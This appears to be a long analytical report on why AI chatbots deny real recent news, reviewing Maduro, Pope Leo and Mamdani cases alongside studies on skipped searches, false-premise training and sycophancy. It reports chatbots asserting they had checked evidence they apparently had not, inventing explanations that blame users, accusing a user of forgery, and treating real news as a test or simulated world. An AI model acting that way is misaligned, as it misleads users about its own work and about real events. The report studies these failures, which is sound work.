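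The *Republic World* test is especially useful because ChatGPT's answers changed within one series of questions. The change makes sense if ChatGPT searched for the question about the capture but not for the one about international law, since a question about legality looks like something a textbook could answer. But the writer calls one of the questions a follow-up, so they probably belonged to a single conversation. ChatGPT would then have called the event fictitious in a conversation that already contained its earlier answers about the capture. A missing search would be only part of the problem, as with the Grok reply that acknowledged the confirmation of Charlie Kirk's death and still mentioned a meme.

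The remark about Trump is also evidence of which model was answering. *Republic World* assumed it was GPT-5.2, but that model's training data covers the first seven months of Trump's second term. A model whose data ended in September 2024 would naturally have described Joe Biden as president. The remark therefore supports the date CJR gives, but not conclusively, because Gemini 3 also sometimes called Trump's election fictional even though its data should have included the result.

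The *Republic World* account is limited evidence. The writer paraphrases most of the replies and describes the first one confusingly, saying that ChatGPT both reported the capture objectively and rejected the premise outright.

The Tow Center was probably right that ChatGPT failed to search on January 3. The success of two rivals in the same test and ChatGPT's later reversals are better evidence for this than the center's own repeat two days later. The researchers attribute such failures to automated routing systems, which may need a small correction. The update that Gizmodo describes had stopped ChatGPT from automatically switching free users to a reasoning model. If Barrett had a free account, the failure to search may have come from the fast model that wrote the denial rather than from a routing system.

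### How often a model skips a search it needs

Even in tests, models fairly often skip searches they need. *Look It Up* (2025) gave several models questions that all required current information, and the models answered between 6.1% and 12.5% of them from memory instead of searching.

Suppose that each of four products independently skips a necessary search with probability *p*. Then

P(at least one skips) = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

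P(at least two skip) = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³.

At the rates in *Look It Up*, the chance that at least one of four chatbots fails is between 22% and 41%, and the chance that at least two fail is between 2% and 8%. ChatGPT's failure in Barrett's test therefore needs no special explanation. Two failures would be unusual if both were ordinary skipped searches, which slightly supports Perplexity's claim that something else went wrong with its answer. The calculation is rough, and it doesn't account for journalists having little reason to report a test in which every chatbot was right.

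The wording of a question affects whether a chatbot searches the web. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others, which is close to ideal. Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, gave usable responses to 191 of the news questions but searched on only 39 of them. It answered 38 of those 39 correctly, so its search tool worked well, and the fault was in how it decided when to search.

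The researchers scored each model by its average points per news question. A model gained a point when it searched and answered correctly, and lost one when it did not search, unless it still gave the right answer for a sound reason. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions that contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent," but only 0.57 to 0.58 on the 83 questions without one. Because the score also depends on correct answers, the drop does not show exactly how many searches the models missed. The researchers conclude that the models were partly responding to the wording rather than to any awareness of what they didn't know.

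The question "Has Donald Trump captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro?" contains no cue about the date. People asking about the morning's news rarely include the date because they assume whoever they are asking knows what day it is.

Models also differ greatly in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the opening messages of 1,000 real users' conversations to four models from different companies, all released in the months after Barrett's test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web in response to 825 of the messages, Grok-4.3 to 766, DeepSeek-v4-flash to 584 and GPT-5.3-chat to 140.

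To test whether the companies' instructions caused the difference, the researchers swapped the search instructions of three OpenAI models, using copies of the system prompts that outsiders had extracted. The older o4-mini model searched for 634 messages with its own instructions and 478 with those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 messages with its own instructions and only 169 with those of o4-mini. How often a model searched therefore depended partly on its instructions, but more on the model itself. If the same was true of the models of January 2026, adding a sentence to ChatGPT's system prompt would have done little to make it search more often.

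This contrast between Claude and GPT-5.3-chat fits the outcome of Barrett's test, perhaps too neatly. Amani and colleagues also collected conversations that users had donated from the companies' own apps, where ChatGPT searched in about 6% of exchanges and Claude in fewer than 3%. The two groups of users asked about different things, so these figures don't show that ChatGPT is more likely to search when asked the same question, but they are a reason not to assume that Claude's app searches more readily for everybody.

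OpenAI has some reason to limit how often ChatGPT searches. In the same study, when Claude chose to search, its answers scored slightly lower for factual accuracy than its answers to the same messages with search switched off (3.29 against 3.41 on a five-point scale). GPT-5.3-chat searched rarely but gained more from it, scoring 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. In OpenAI's own tests on users' questions, 93.9% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers contained no errors with search available, compared with 88.0% without it. A company could easily conclude from these numbers that skipping a search usually does little harm, but averages can hide the problem with breaking news. Without a search, an answer about that morning's raid was almost certain to be uninformed.

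A ChatGPT user can force a search by clicking the web search icon. But that helps only users who already suspect that the chatbot hasn't searched, and ChatGPT's reply to Barrett gave the impression that it knew what was in the headlines and on social media.

### Still denying the capture in April

The Mamdani argument described earlier began as one about Maduro. In That Howling Infinite recounts a conversation about American foreign policy, more than three months after the raid, in which the user mentioned the capture in passing. ChatGPT replied that Maduro was still in power and that the arrest "simply isn't part of the verifiable record." It said an arrest would have led to emergency sessions at the United Nations, broken diplomatic relations and threats from Venezuela's allies, and "none of that has occurred."

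This is a more elaborate version of the mistake in the President Holt case. ChatGPT lacked information about the aftermath for the same reason it lacked information about the raid, so the missing aftermath was not separate evidence that the raid hadn't happened.

The user then passed on Claude's criticism that ChatGPT should have admitted it might be out of date. ChatGPT agreed, and said it should have replied that it did not know of the event and that a recent claim would need checking. But in the same message it insisted that there was no credible evidence of an arrest and that this was not a gap in its training data.

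Next the user pasted in a list of sources that included CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR and the Congressional Research Service. ChatGPT offered three explanations for the list: an AI search tool might have invented a consensus, someone might have faked the pages, or years of speculation about Maduro's fall might have made a false story feel true. It had reason to doubt the list, which consisted of names that anyone could type, without links or quotations. But the obvious next step was to check CNN's site, and ChatGPT wrote that it would need overwhelming evidence and was "not seeing it," as if it had looked. It isn't clear from the blog whether search was switched on.

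A training cutoff alone may explain why ChatGPT seemed to have information about the conflict with Iran but not about Maduro's capture, although Claude suggested to the user that it could not. Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025, before GPT-5.2's training data ended that August. Sanae Takaichi, whose appointment ChatGPT had also denied to this user, became prime minister of Japan in October, and the raid on Caracas came in January 2026. If GPT-5.2 or a model with a similar cutoff was answering, its training data would have covered the bombing but neither of the later events.

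## How common are such denials beyond the publicized cases?

If people asked chatbots ten million questions a day about fresh news, and only one answer in 100,000 were a denial, there would still be 100 denials a day, enough for a steady supply of screenshots. But some denials also go unpublicized, because someone who asks whether a rumor is true may believe the denial. The users who complained about Maduro or Pope Leo already knew the truth.

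No published study seems to have measured how often chatbots deny true recent events, which would require asking them about many such events and counting the denials. Several studies have measured something close to this, and some of them include denials that the researchers weren't looking for.

### The European broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports on a test the union organized with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches by the public, and the organizers did not pick them to trip up the assistants. Journalists graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant problems with sources were the most common, appearing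 in 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

Neither the 45% nor the 20% figure measures how often chatbots deny real news. The 20% includes altered quotations, wrong numbers and misdescribed laws. The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common issues but gives no separate figure for it. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) also counts all kinds of factual error together, reporting them in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections.

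Most of the outdated answers that EBU quotes are simple. ChatGPT referred to Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany after he had left office. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the result from 2024 instead of the one from the previous month. Copilot also named Francis as the pope in an answer that included the date of his death.

Gemini denied a real event when asked "Why were NASA astronauts stuck in space?" Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had gone to the International Space Station for eight days and stayed for nine months because their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that "NASA astronauts have not been stuck in space" and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that the idea was "a misconception," and listed films and misinformation among the possible reasons for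 the user's confusion.

Unlike a viral screenshot, these two replies come from a set of tests, so we can roughly estimate how common such denials were. The broadcasters ran 23 sets of tests, since Yle tested in two languages, so Gemini answered the question at most 23 times. At least two of those answers, or about 9%, were denials. For all four assistants together, at least two in 92 were denials, or about 2%. Both rates could be higher, because the EBU gave examples and not a full count. This was also one of the easier questions in the study, and only 16% of the answers had significant problems other than sourcing. The astronauts had been in the news since the summer of 2024, so a knowledge cutoff is a less obvious explanation than it was in the Maduro case.

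The study probably understates the trouble assistants have with breaking news. The organizers had to settle the questions well in advance, so the questions were less likely to cover developing stories. The broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that many of them use to keep AI assistants off their sites. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have prompted the assistant to search. Declining to answer would have been safer, but the assistants did so for only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added.

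In the BBC's part of the research, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in December 2024 to 25%. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared.

### Why catching fake news is a different test

Most regular tests of chatbots and the news measure how often chatbots accept false stories, not how often they reject true ones. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), for instance, tested 11 chatbots in May 2026 on ten claims, all of them false.

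NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a similar experiment with NewsGuard, published in August. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July they put the questions to six chatbots with web access, which debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge a story in 12 of 180 answers (7%). Ordinary search engines failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, which happened in 18 of 120 cases (15%).

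This is a good result, but a chatbot that called all news a hoax would have scored perfectly. As an example, two hypothetical chatbots each answer 1,000 questions about the news, 900 about true stories and 100 about false ones.

| | False stories it rejects | True stories it rejects | Errors on 100 false stories | Errors on 900 true stories | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious chatbot | 95% | 20% | 5 | 180 | 185 |
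| Trusting chatbot | 75% | 1% | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The suspicious chatbot scores much better on a test that contains only false stories, but it makes more than five times as many errors overall. A company that tuned its chatbot to do well on such tests could, without noticing, make it deny real news more often.

One of NPR's questions does give a hint about how chatbots treat true news. NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled in June. A good answer had to accept that the attack happened and reject only the claim that Ukraine was responsible. All the chatbots challenged the premise, and Gemini wrote that Russia was trying to deflect blame "after a major military strike." So Gemini, at least, rejected the propaganda without denying a surprising recent event.

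The British fact-checking charity Full Fact published its own results the same month. Since February its reporters had been asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims they were about to check, then asking again once their articles were online. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. In most of them, a chatbot accepted an AI-generated image as real or misidentified footage. Four entries on the published list go the other way:

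- Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact's article came out. The list counts these as two errors.
- Grok denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.
- Grok stated that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

Full Fact's count of four denials among 39 errors also doesn't show how often chatbots deny real news, because Full Fact doesn't give the number of answers it checked. Its reporters mostly check claims that look false, so the chatbots had few true claims to deny.

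Grok's denial that Mamdani was mayor is the most interesting error, because ChatGPT had made the same one in April. Full Fact had asked Grok whether the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned Mamdani from the country. Grok correctly answered no but attributed to Mamdani a remark he had never made. When the reporters asked again after publishing their article, Grok dropped the remark but denied that Mamdani was mayor. Grok had used Full Fact's articles in some of its other second answers, so it probably had web access here too, and any recent article about Mamdani would have mentioned that he was mayor. A missing search therefore doesn't explain the error very well.

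OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used the API instead of the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. The objection about the API is fair, since an app and the API can give different answers, but many people also use these models through other companies' products, which rely on the API. Google's retest is less persuasive because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, when the fact-checks were already online and available to Gemini.

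### Tests with true news

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) comes closer to the right test. For two weeks in February 2026, the researchers wrote questions each day from that day's BBC News reports in six regional services. About 12% of the 12,600 answers they collected from six chatbots were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% correctly. In 38.8% of the errors, the chatbot had not found relevant material, and in another 32.7%, it had answered from a source on the same topic that gave different facts. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer.

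However, these questions were multiple-choice. A question that offers several possible death tolls for an earthquake leaves little room to deny that it happened. Accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower in a parallel test where the chatbots wrote their own answers, but the researchers did not report how many of the additional errors were denials.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7% in the same two weeks in which the blogger recorded it reasoning about a "simulated" present and treating the news of 2026 as fiction. Such doubts were therefore either rare or seldom affected its answers. The researchers also slipped false details into some questions, and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of them. That figure does not show how often it objected to true details, and a model that often objects to false details may often object to true ones too.

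Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* measured stale answers in current products. In early July 2026, its author put 50 questions to 15 assistants in their default consumer settings, once in German and once in English. Forty-four of the questions concerned facts that had recently changed, such as prices, laws and officeholders. The other six were controls, about facts that had not changed. The article reports 242 outdated or wrong answers out of 1,500, or 16%. But the 1,500 includes the control questions, which every assistant got right. On the facts that had changed, the error rate was

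242 / (15 × 2 × 44) = 242 / 1,320 ≈ 18%.

Out of 100 answers each, Claude got none wrong, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 16 and Copilot 52. The article attributes the differences to how readily each product searched the web, but Copilot visibly ran searches and still did worst. The language of the question could also matter. ChatGPT gave the current German tax rate on restaurant meals when asked in German but an old one when asked in English. The article appeared in a trade publication for search marketers and describes its counts as "directional, not lab-grade."

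The errors all favored the old state of affairs. In 195 control answers, including some from a repeat run, no assistant reported a change that had not happened. One would expect this bias behind a denial, since an assistant has to rely on outdated information before it can defend it. But a question such as "What is the current version of Android?" contains no claim to contradict, so the test cannot show how many of the 242 answers would have turned into denials if the user had objected.

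### What a transcript can prove

A transcript can show what a chatbot answered, but it usually omits the details needed to explain the answer, such as the model's version, the system prompt and whether search was on. A screenshot can show even less, because someone may have cropped out earlier messages. If one of those messages told the chatbot to pretend it was 2023, a reader who saw only the last reply would not know.

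Companies also change their products before anyone else can check the reported errors. NPR gave Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had failed on, and Bing no longer produces a summary for those questions. Google told NPR that it had already updated some of its answers. Reporters have good reason to ask a company for comment before they publish, but readers who then try the same questions may be testing a different version of the product.

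Chatbots' answers vary even without such interventions, as they did about the pope. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, reports on a project that asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The project found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer.

A failed attempt to reproduce a denial is therefore weak evidence against it. Suppose that a chatbot denies some event in one answer out of five. If a screenshot of such a denial is genuine, a single repeat will still come out right 80% of the time. If the screenshot is a forgery and the chatbot never makes the mistake, the repeat will always come out right. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 1 = 0.8, so someone who gave odds of 9 to 1 that the screenshot was genuine should still give 7.2 to 1. More repeats help, but slowly. The chance that *n*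 of them all come out right is

(1 − 0.2)ⁿ,

which falls below 5% only at the fourteenth attempt. Even then, the company may have fixed the problem in the meantime.

Two days after the raid, the Tow Center's researchers got a correct answer about Maduro from ChatGPT, as they describe in Columbia Journalism Review. This showed that ChatGPT could answer correctly by then, but not whether the answer *Wired* got had been typical. A repeat test is much more informative when it reproduces the error, because the evidence no longer depends on the first user's honesty. Repeating a test is easiest with open-weight models such as gpt-oss-20b, whose files stay the same. Anyone could still ask that model a thousand times who won the 2024 election and publish its error rate.

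### Do current chatbots still do it?

Putting the old questions to the newest models would prove very little. The training data of the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models already covers Leo's election, Mamdani's inauguration and the capture of Maduro, so they could answer correctly from training alone. A fair test would use surprising events from after each model's cutoff, with search on and off, and would include questions that assume the event happened.

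Current chatbots still give outdated answers. In July, Search Engine World tested the versions of assistants that ordinary users get and found outdated answers in most of them. Full Fact's October report also found chatbots presenting outdated information as current. It covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. However, none of the five repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions.

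The evidence on denials is thinner and slightly older. The most recent denials recorded by a named tester came from Grok and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both used through the API, and Full Fact published them in August. ChatGPT's denials in April came from an unknown version. The published tests of consumer apps from the second half of 2026 include no case of a chatbot telling a user that a real event was a hoax, but none of those tests was designed to detect this. Better searching may well have made denials rare in the main apps. However, Grok's error about Mamdani is a reason not to assume that search prevents them, and a downloaded model without a search tool still has no access to news from after its training data ends.

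## What caused the denials?

ChatGPT's training data was too old to include Pope Leo XIV's election, but the chatbot could have answered that it had no information about him. Another cause must have led it to deny that he existed, and a third to suggest that someone had been joking.

A language model can be unaware of a real paper without calling it fabricated. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how often models make that false claim by asking them whether entries in a bibliography were real or fabricated. GPT-5.1, one of the models that may have answered *Wired*'s question about Maduro, called 41.1% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 fabricated. It did the same for 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, which the researchers treated as too recent for its training data.

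The researchers then added a short note to the prompt, reminding the model that its training data had a cutoff and telling it to answer "uncertain" if it could not confidently recall a paper. GPT-5.1 now answered "uncertain" for 94.4% of the recent entries and called none of the remaining real papers fabricated. Its training data was the same in both runs, so the data alone cannot explain why it had chosen "fabricated" over "uncertain." But with the note, GPT-5.1 also answered "uncertain" for 52.7% of a sample of older entries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 48.9% of the recent entries and only 8.7% of the older ones.

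Models also differ in how they treat papers they don't recognize. In a separate test on 150 real papers, Kim and colleagues gave each model a title and a year and asked for the authors and venue. GPT-5.1 could not name any paper's authors and called 92% of the papers fabricated. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of the papers whose authors it could not name. It caught about 75% of the fabricated entries in the main test that month, so it wasn't simply accepting everything. It may have seen some of the papers in training without being able to list their authors. The percentages don't carry over to ordinary conversations about the news, since the task was to look for fabrications.

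### The evidence in each case

Seven causes could have contributed to the publicized denials. In the table, a cause is "stated" if the company named it, "inferred" if a transcript, a tester's account or a model's published details suggest it, and "unknown" if public information doesn't establish whether it contributed.

| Case | Old data | No search | Weaker model | Blocked topic | Training to doubt | Suspicion of a trick or test | Sticking to an earlier answer |
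|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, Trump shooting | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok, Kirk killing | Inferred | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred |
| gpt-oss-20b, 2024 election | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ChatGPT, Pope Leo | Inferred | Inferred | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
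| Gemini 3, the year | Inferred | Inferred | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred | Inferred |
| ChatGPT, Maduro (January) | Inferred | Inferred | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Perplexity, Maduro | Inferred | Unknown | Stated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ChatGPT, Maduro and Mamdani (April) | Inferred | Inferred | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred |

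Companies stated a cause in only three of the table's 56 cells. Every cell in the column for training to doubt, meaning training to reject false premises and resist misinformation, is unknown because no company has named it as a cause and a transcript cannot show how a model was trained. The only outside evidence comes from experiments on other systems.

### Why the news did not reach the answer

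Old training data played some part in every case, but it does not explain the denials on its own. Claude and Gemini also had no training data about the raid on Caracas, and they did not deny it.

Newer training data also doesn't fully solve the problem. GPT-5.4's training data runs to August 2025, yet Kim and colleagues found that it called 28.0% of real papers from 2024 or earlier fabricated. GPT-5.1 called 56.2% of the same papers fabricated. Training text contains little about most papers, so a model can fail to recognize one even when its data covers the period. A model could similarly fail to recognize an event from the last weeks before its cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because their makers used text from different periods at different stages of training.

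Failing to search is a good explanation for ChatGPT's January denial of Maduro's capture. *Look It Up* asked four models 288 questions about recent changes, and they never answered correctly without searching. But even with search available, they answered only 61% to 71% of the questions correctly. Most failed searches failed because the model worded its query badly or found poor sources.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) examined what happens after a search, using 225 facts that had changed since the models' cutoffs. PayPal, for example, got a new chief executive in March 2026. When the researchers asked in August whether his predecessor, Alex Chriss, held the job, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna searched, opened none of the 18 results and wrongly confirmed that he did. Across the study, when the model used its own search tool, it answered without opening a page 53.6% of the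 time.

The researchers also tested gpt-oss-20b, which had named Biden as the winner of the 2024 election in its answer to The Register. It endorsed outdated claims about sports in 11 of 47 answers when it had to find the right page itself, but in only 1 of 50 when the researchers put the same page in the prompt. With the same change, errors by Google's Gemma 4 fell from 14 in 50 answers to none. Endorsing an old claim is slightly different from denying a new one, but the comparison shows that turning on a search tool doesn't guarantee that the model will read the news.

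A search can even make a denial more likely if the model treats an empty result as proof that something is fake. Kim and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 12.7% of real papers fabricated when it had no tools and 43.1% when it could look papers up. The models with tools tended to call a paper fabricated as soon as one database returned no match, although every database has gaps. The same error may explain Grok's claim that searches of Trump's accounts showed no announcement of Kirk's death, if Grok searched at all.

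A blocked topic explains Meta AI's refusals but not its denials, since a block that worked as intended would have produced only refusals.

### Why a model rejects news it has read

Some models reject true news even when the prompt includes evidence for it. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected true claims about events of 2024 and 2025 from Wikipedia's "Current events" pages. Every event came after the training cutoffs of all seven models tested. The researchers kept 3,995 claims that the models got wrong without evidence, then asked again with text from Wikipedia's sources in the prompt. The middle column of the table gives the share of claims that each model then accepted.

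The last column shows the share of initially correct verdicts that each model abandoned after the researchers gave it falsified evidence. These shares are calculated from the rates in the paper and cover a separate set of older claims.

| Model | Accepted true news after reading the evidence | Abandoned a correct verdict after reading false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% | 49% |
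| DeepSeek-v3 | 57% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 45% |
| Phi-4 | 25% | 51% |

Llama3-8B accepted nearly all the true news, but it was also the most easily misled. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 rejected about three-quarters of the true claims, but this was not a sign of good judgment about sources, because false evidence still overturned about half of their correct verdicts.

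The researchers supplied the evidence themselves, so a failed search can't explain the denials here. Routing to a weaker model is also doubtful as a general explanation, because Llama3-8B is one of the smallest models in the table and the most likely to accept the news. A router may still send a question to a weak model that also happens to be prone to denial, or to one without current information, as may have happened at Perplexity.

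Because of how the claims were selected, the experiment cannot show how often models deny news when they have no evidence, but it does show how firmly some of them do it. Phi-4 gave the same wrong verdict in every repeated run on 95% of the claims, and GPT-4o-mini did so on 86%, although the events happened after their training. The models had to answer true or false, which may have made them firmer than they would be in conversation. They are also older than the models in most of the 2026 cases.

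Officeholders and dates may be especially hard to update. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that text in the prompt changed models' answers less often for facts that change regularly than for facts that never change. Users would want the opposite, since a newer source should take precedence on facts such as who is president.

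Training to challenge users' mistakes may explain much of this resistance. Companies have good reason to train models this way, because people often ask questions that assume something false, known as a false presupposition. One test set includes the question "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) found that a GPT model rejected 84% of the false presuppositions it was given, a Llama model 50% and a Mistral model only 2%.

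However, methods that catch more false premises also tend to reject more true ones. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) found this in tests on five families of models. The errors came mainly from the step that checks each premise, because the models often rejected what they could not verify. Among premises the researchers built from a database of facts, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of the false ones but also 23.7% of the true ones.

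Those rates would be troublesome in ordinary use, where most premises are true. Wang and colleagues examined 100 real questions to chatbots and found a false premise in about 13%. If Gemini checked the premises of such questions with the same accuracy, the share of its rejections that fell on true premises would be

(0.87 × 0.237) / (0.87 × 0.237 + 0.13 × 0.937) ≈ 0.63.

Nearly two-thirds of its objections would be wrong. Real premises may be easier or harder to check than those in the test, so this is only an illustration.

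*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found a similar pattern in small models. When a prompt told a model to check premises, it challenged sound ones as well as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Wagner connects such errors to the closed-world rule in logic, which treats anything without support as false. The rule works for a complete train timetable, because if no 5:15 train is listed, there isn't one. It fails for a model's training data, which is an incomplete record of events in any period and contains almost nothing from after the cutoff.

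A company may also teach its chatbot not to give in when users insist on something false. AI researchers call excessive agreement with users sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's answer. Half of the claims were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a supposedly reliable source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

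So the model that was better at resisting users also resisted reliable sources. Prompts against sycophancy had the same side effect, although they mentioned only users. This could help explain why ChatGPT dismissed a list of news organizations in the April argument about Maduro. But a model usually has some relevant knowledge about exam questions, so relying on its own answer is more justified there than with news.

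Other systems have had the same problem. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) describes a filter for a model that keeps learning from new claims. The filter held back claims that contradicted what the model had already learned, and on its own it blocked about three-quarters of true updates. Such a filter cannot distinguish a lie about a known fact from news that changes the fact. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) describes a detector that labeled a real video of a construction accident fake because it rated the injury as too improbable. It also misjudged another real video, partly because it treated February 29, 2024, as a date that had never existed.

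These experiments make this cause plausible but don't prove it for any of the publicized cases, because none of them examined how OpenAI, Google or xAI trained the chatbots involved. The cause also fits ChatGPT's reply to Barrett, which looks like a rejected premise, better than gpt-oss-20b's story of a Biden victory, which looks more like a bad guess about how the election would end.

### Why the user got the blame

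A chatbot could deny an event without explaining why the user believed in it. When it adds an explanation, the reason may be that graders reward one. Wang and colleagues scored answers to questions with false premises on a five-point scale adapted from earlier research. An answer earned three points for saying that the premise needed checking, and all five only if it fully explained why the user was wrong.

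That is a reasonable way to grade replies to a false premise, such as that Anne Frank was Goethe's mother. A model trained on a similar scale would learn to follow a rejection with an explanation of the user's mistake. But when the premise is true, the model has to invent a mistake. Wang and colleagues avoided rewarding this by using a separate scale for true premises, which took points off for needless doubt. The companies have not disclosed whether they do the same.

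ChatGPT's reply about Maduro fits this conjecture. Sensational headlines and social media misinformation could explain almost any false rumor, so the model could offer these explanations without any information about what people in Venezuela had seen that morning.

Suspicion of a trick or a test better explains the more personal accusations, such as Gemini 3's claim that Karpathy was forging evidence. In February, Gemini also treated real news as a test in its displayed reasoning, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model took consistent dates in mid-2026 as a sign of a simulated world. Most other cases show no sign of such suspicion. When ChatGPT explained the news about Maduro, for example, it implied that the user had been misled rather than that the user was lying.

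The denial may also have caused the suspicion. Once Gemini had told Karpathy that it was not 2025, forgery was one of the few explanations for articles from that year that fit its claim. This cannot explain the February doubts, which arose without any argument over the date.

Sticking to an earlier answer would explain why some denials grew more elaborate, as in Gemini's argument with Karpathy and ChatGPT's in April, but it cannot explain a denial in the first reply, as in Barrett's test.

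Models sometimes abandon an earlier answer when challenged. ChatGPT conceded Kirk's death as soon as Blum corrected it, and Claude Sonnet 5's 78% in the sycophancy experiment shows that some models give in readily. Adding evidence doesn't always help persuade a model. Feng and colleagues found that putting updated facts in the prompt could make a model's reasoning worse than providing none, and that the harm grew with the number of facts. A user who suspects that a chatbot is just defending its earlier answer could paste the same evidence into a new conversation.

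### What a chatbot's own explanation is worth

ChatGPT's explanation for its denial of Pope Leo was that its training data ended in June 2024, and Gemini 3's explanation to Karpathy was that its "internal clock" had been wrong. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused the denials, because a model generates them as likely text, like any other answer. The conversation may show that search results have appeared since the model's last reply, but the model ordinarily has no record of why a router chose it or why no search ran earlier, and it cannot look up how its makers trained it.

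According to *LLMLagBench*, some models give a training cutoff that is too early and also make up events from long after their training ended. A chatbot that blames its cutoff may therefore give the wrong date for it.

Wagner's experiments show that a model's answers can also leave out information that researchers can find inside the model. Wagner asked five small models whether the premises of real Reddit questions were sound. The score was the chance of rating a randomly chosen sound question above one with a false premise, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.67. Simple statistical tools applied to the same models' internal activity scored up to 0.78, a moderate improvement.

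A chatbot's citations can be equally misleading about where its answer came from. When models tested by Walters and colleagues were asked for a source and gave an outdated answer, 27 of their 33 citations led to pages that contradicted the answer. A reader who saw only the link would assume the answer came from that page. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found a related problem in fact-checking, where models sometimes reached the right verdict with incorrect reasoning.

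A model's stated confidence is no better a guide to whether it is right. *Look It Up* measured how closely models' stated confidence matched their accuracy on questions about older facts. With web search available, GPT-5 mini's answers became more accurate, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.10 to 0.27 on a scale of 0 to 1.

These studies did not ask chatbots to explain a denial, so they are only indirect evidence about the cases. A chatbot's account can still be a useful lead when an outside record supports it, as OpenAI's release notes did for ChatGPT's June 2024 date.

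### A flaw in the model or in the product?

Marcus blames the architecture of language models, arguing that they correlate words and lack "stable, revisable world models," so they will always fail when something new happens. Companies then hide the failures one at a time with what Marcus calls "band-aids."

The Tow Center's researchers blame the product around the model. *Wired* had called the wrong answers about Maduro "expected behavior" for systems with a knowledge cutoff. The researchers replied in *Columbia Journalism Review* that companies advertise live search as the remedy for old data, so failing to search when asked a plain question about the news is "a product defect." They also objected to *Wired*'s reminder that chatbots are often stuck in the past, because it leaves users to anticipate decisions they can't see or control.

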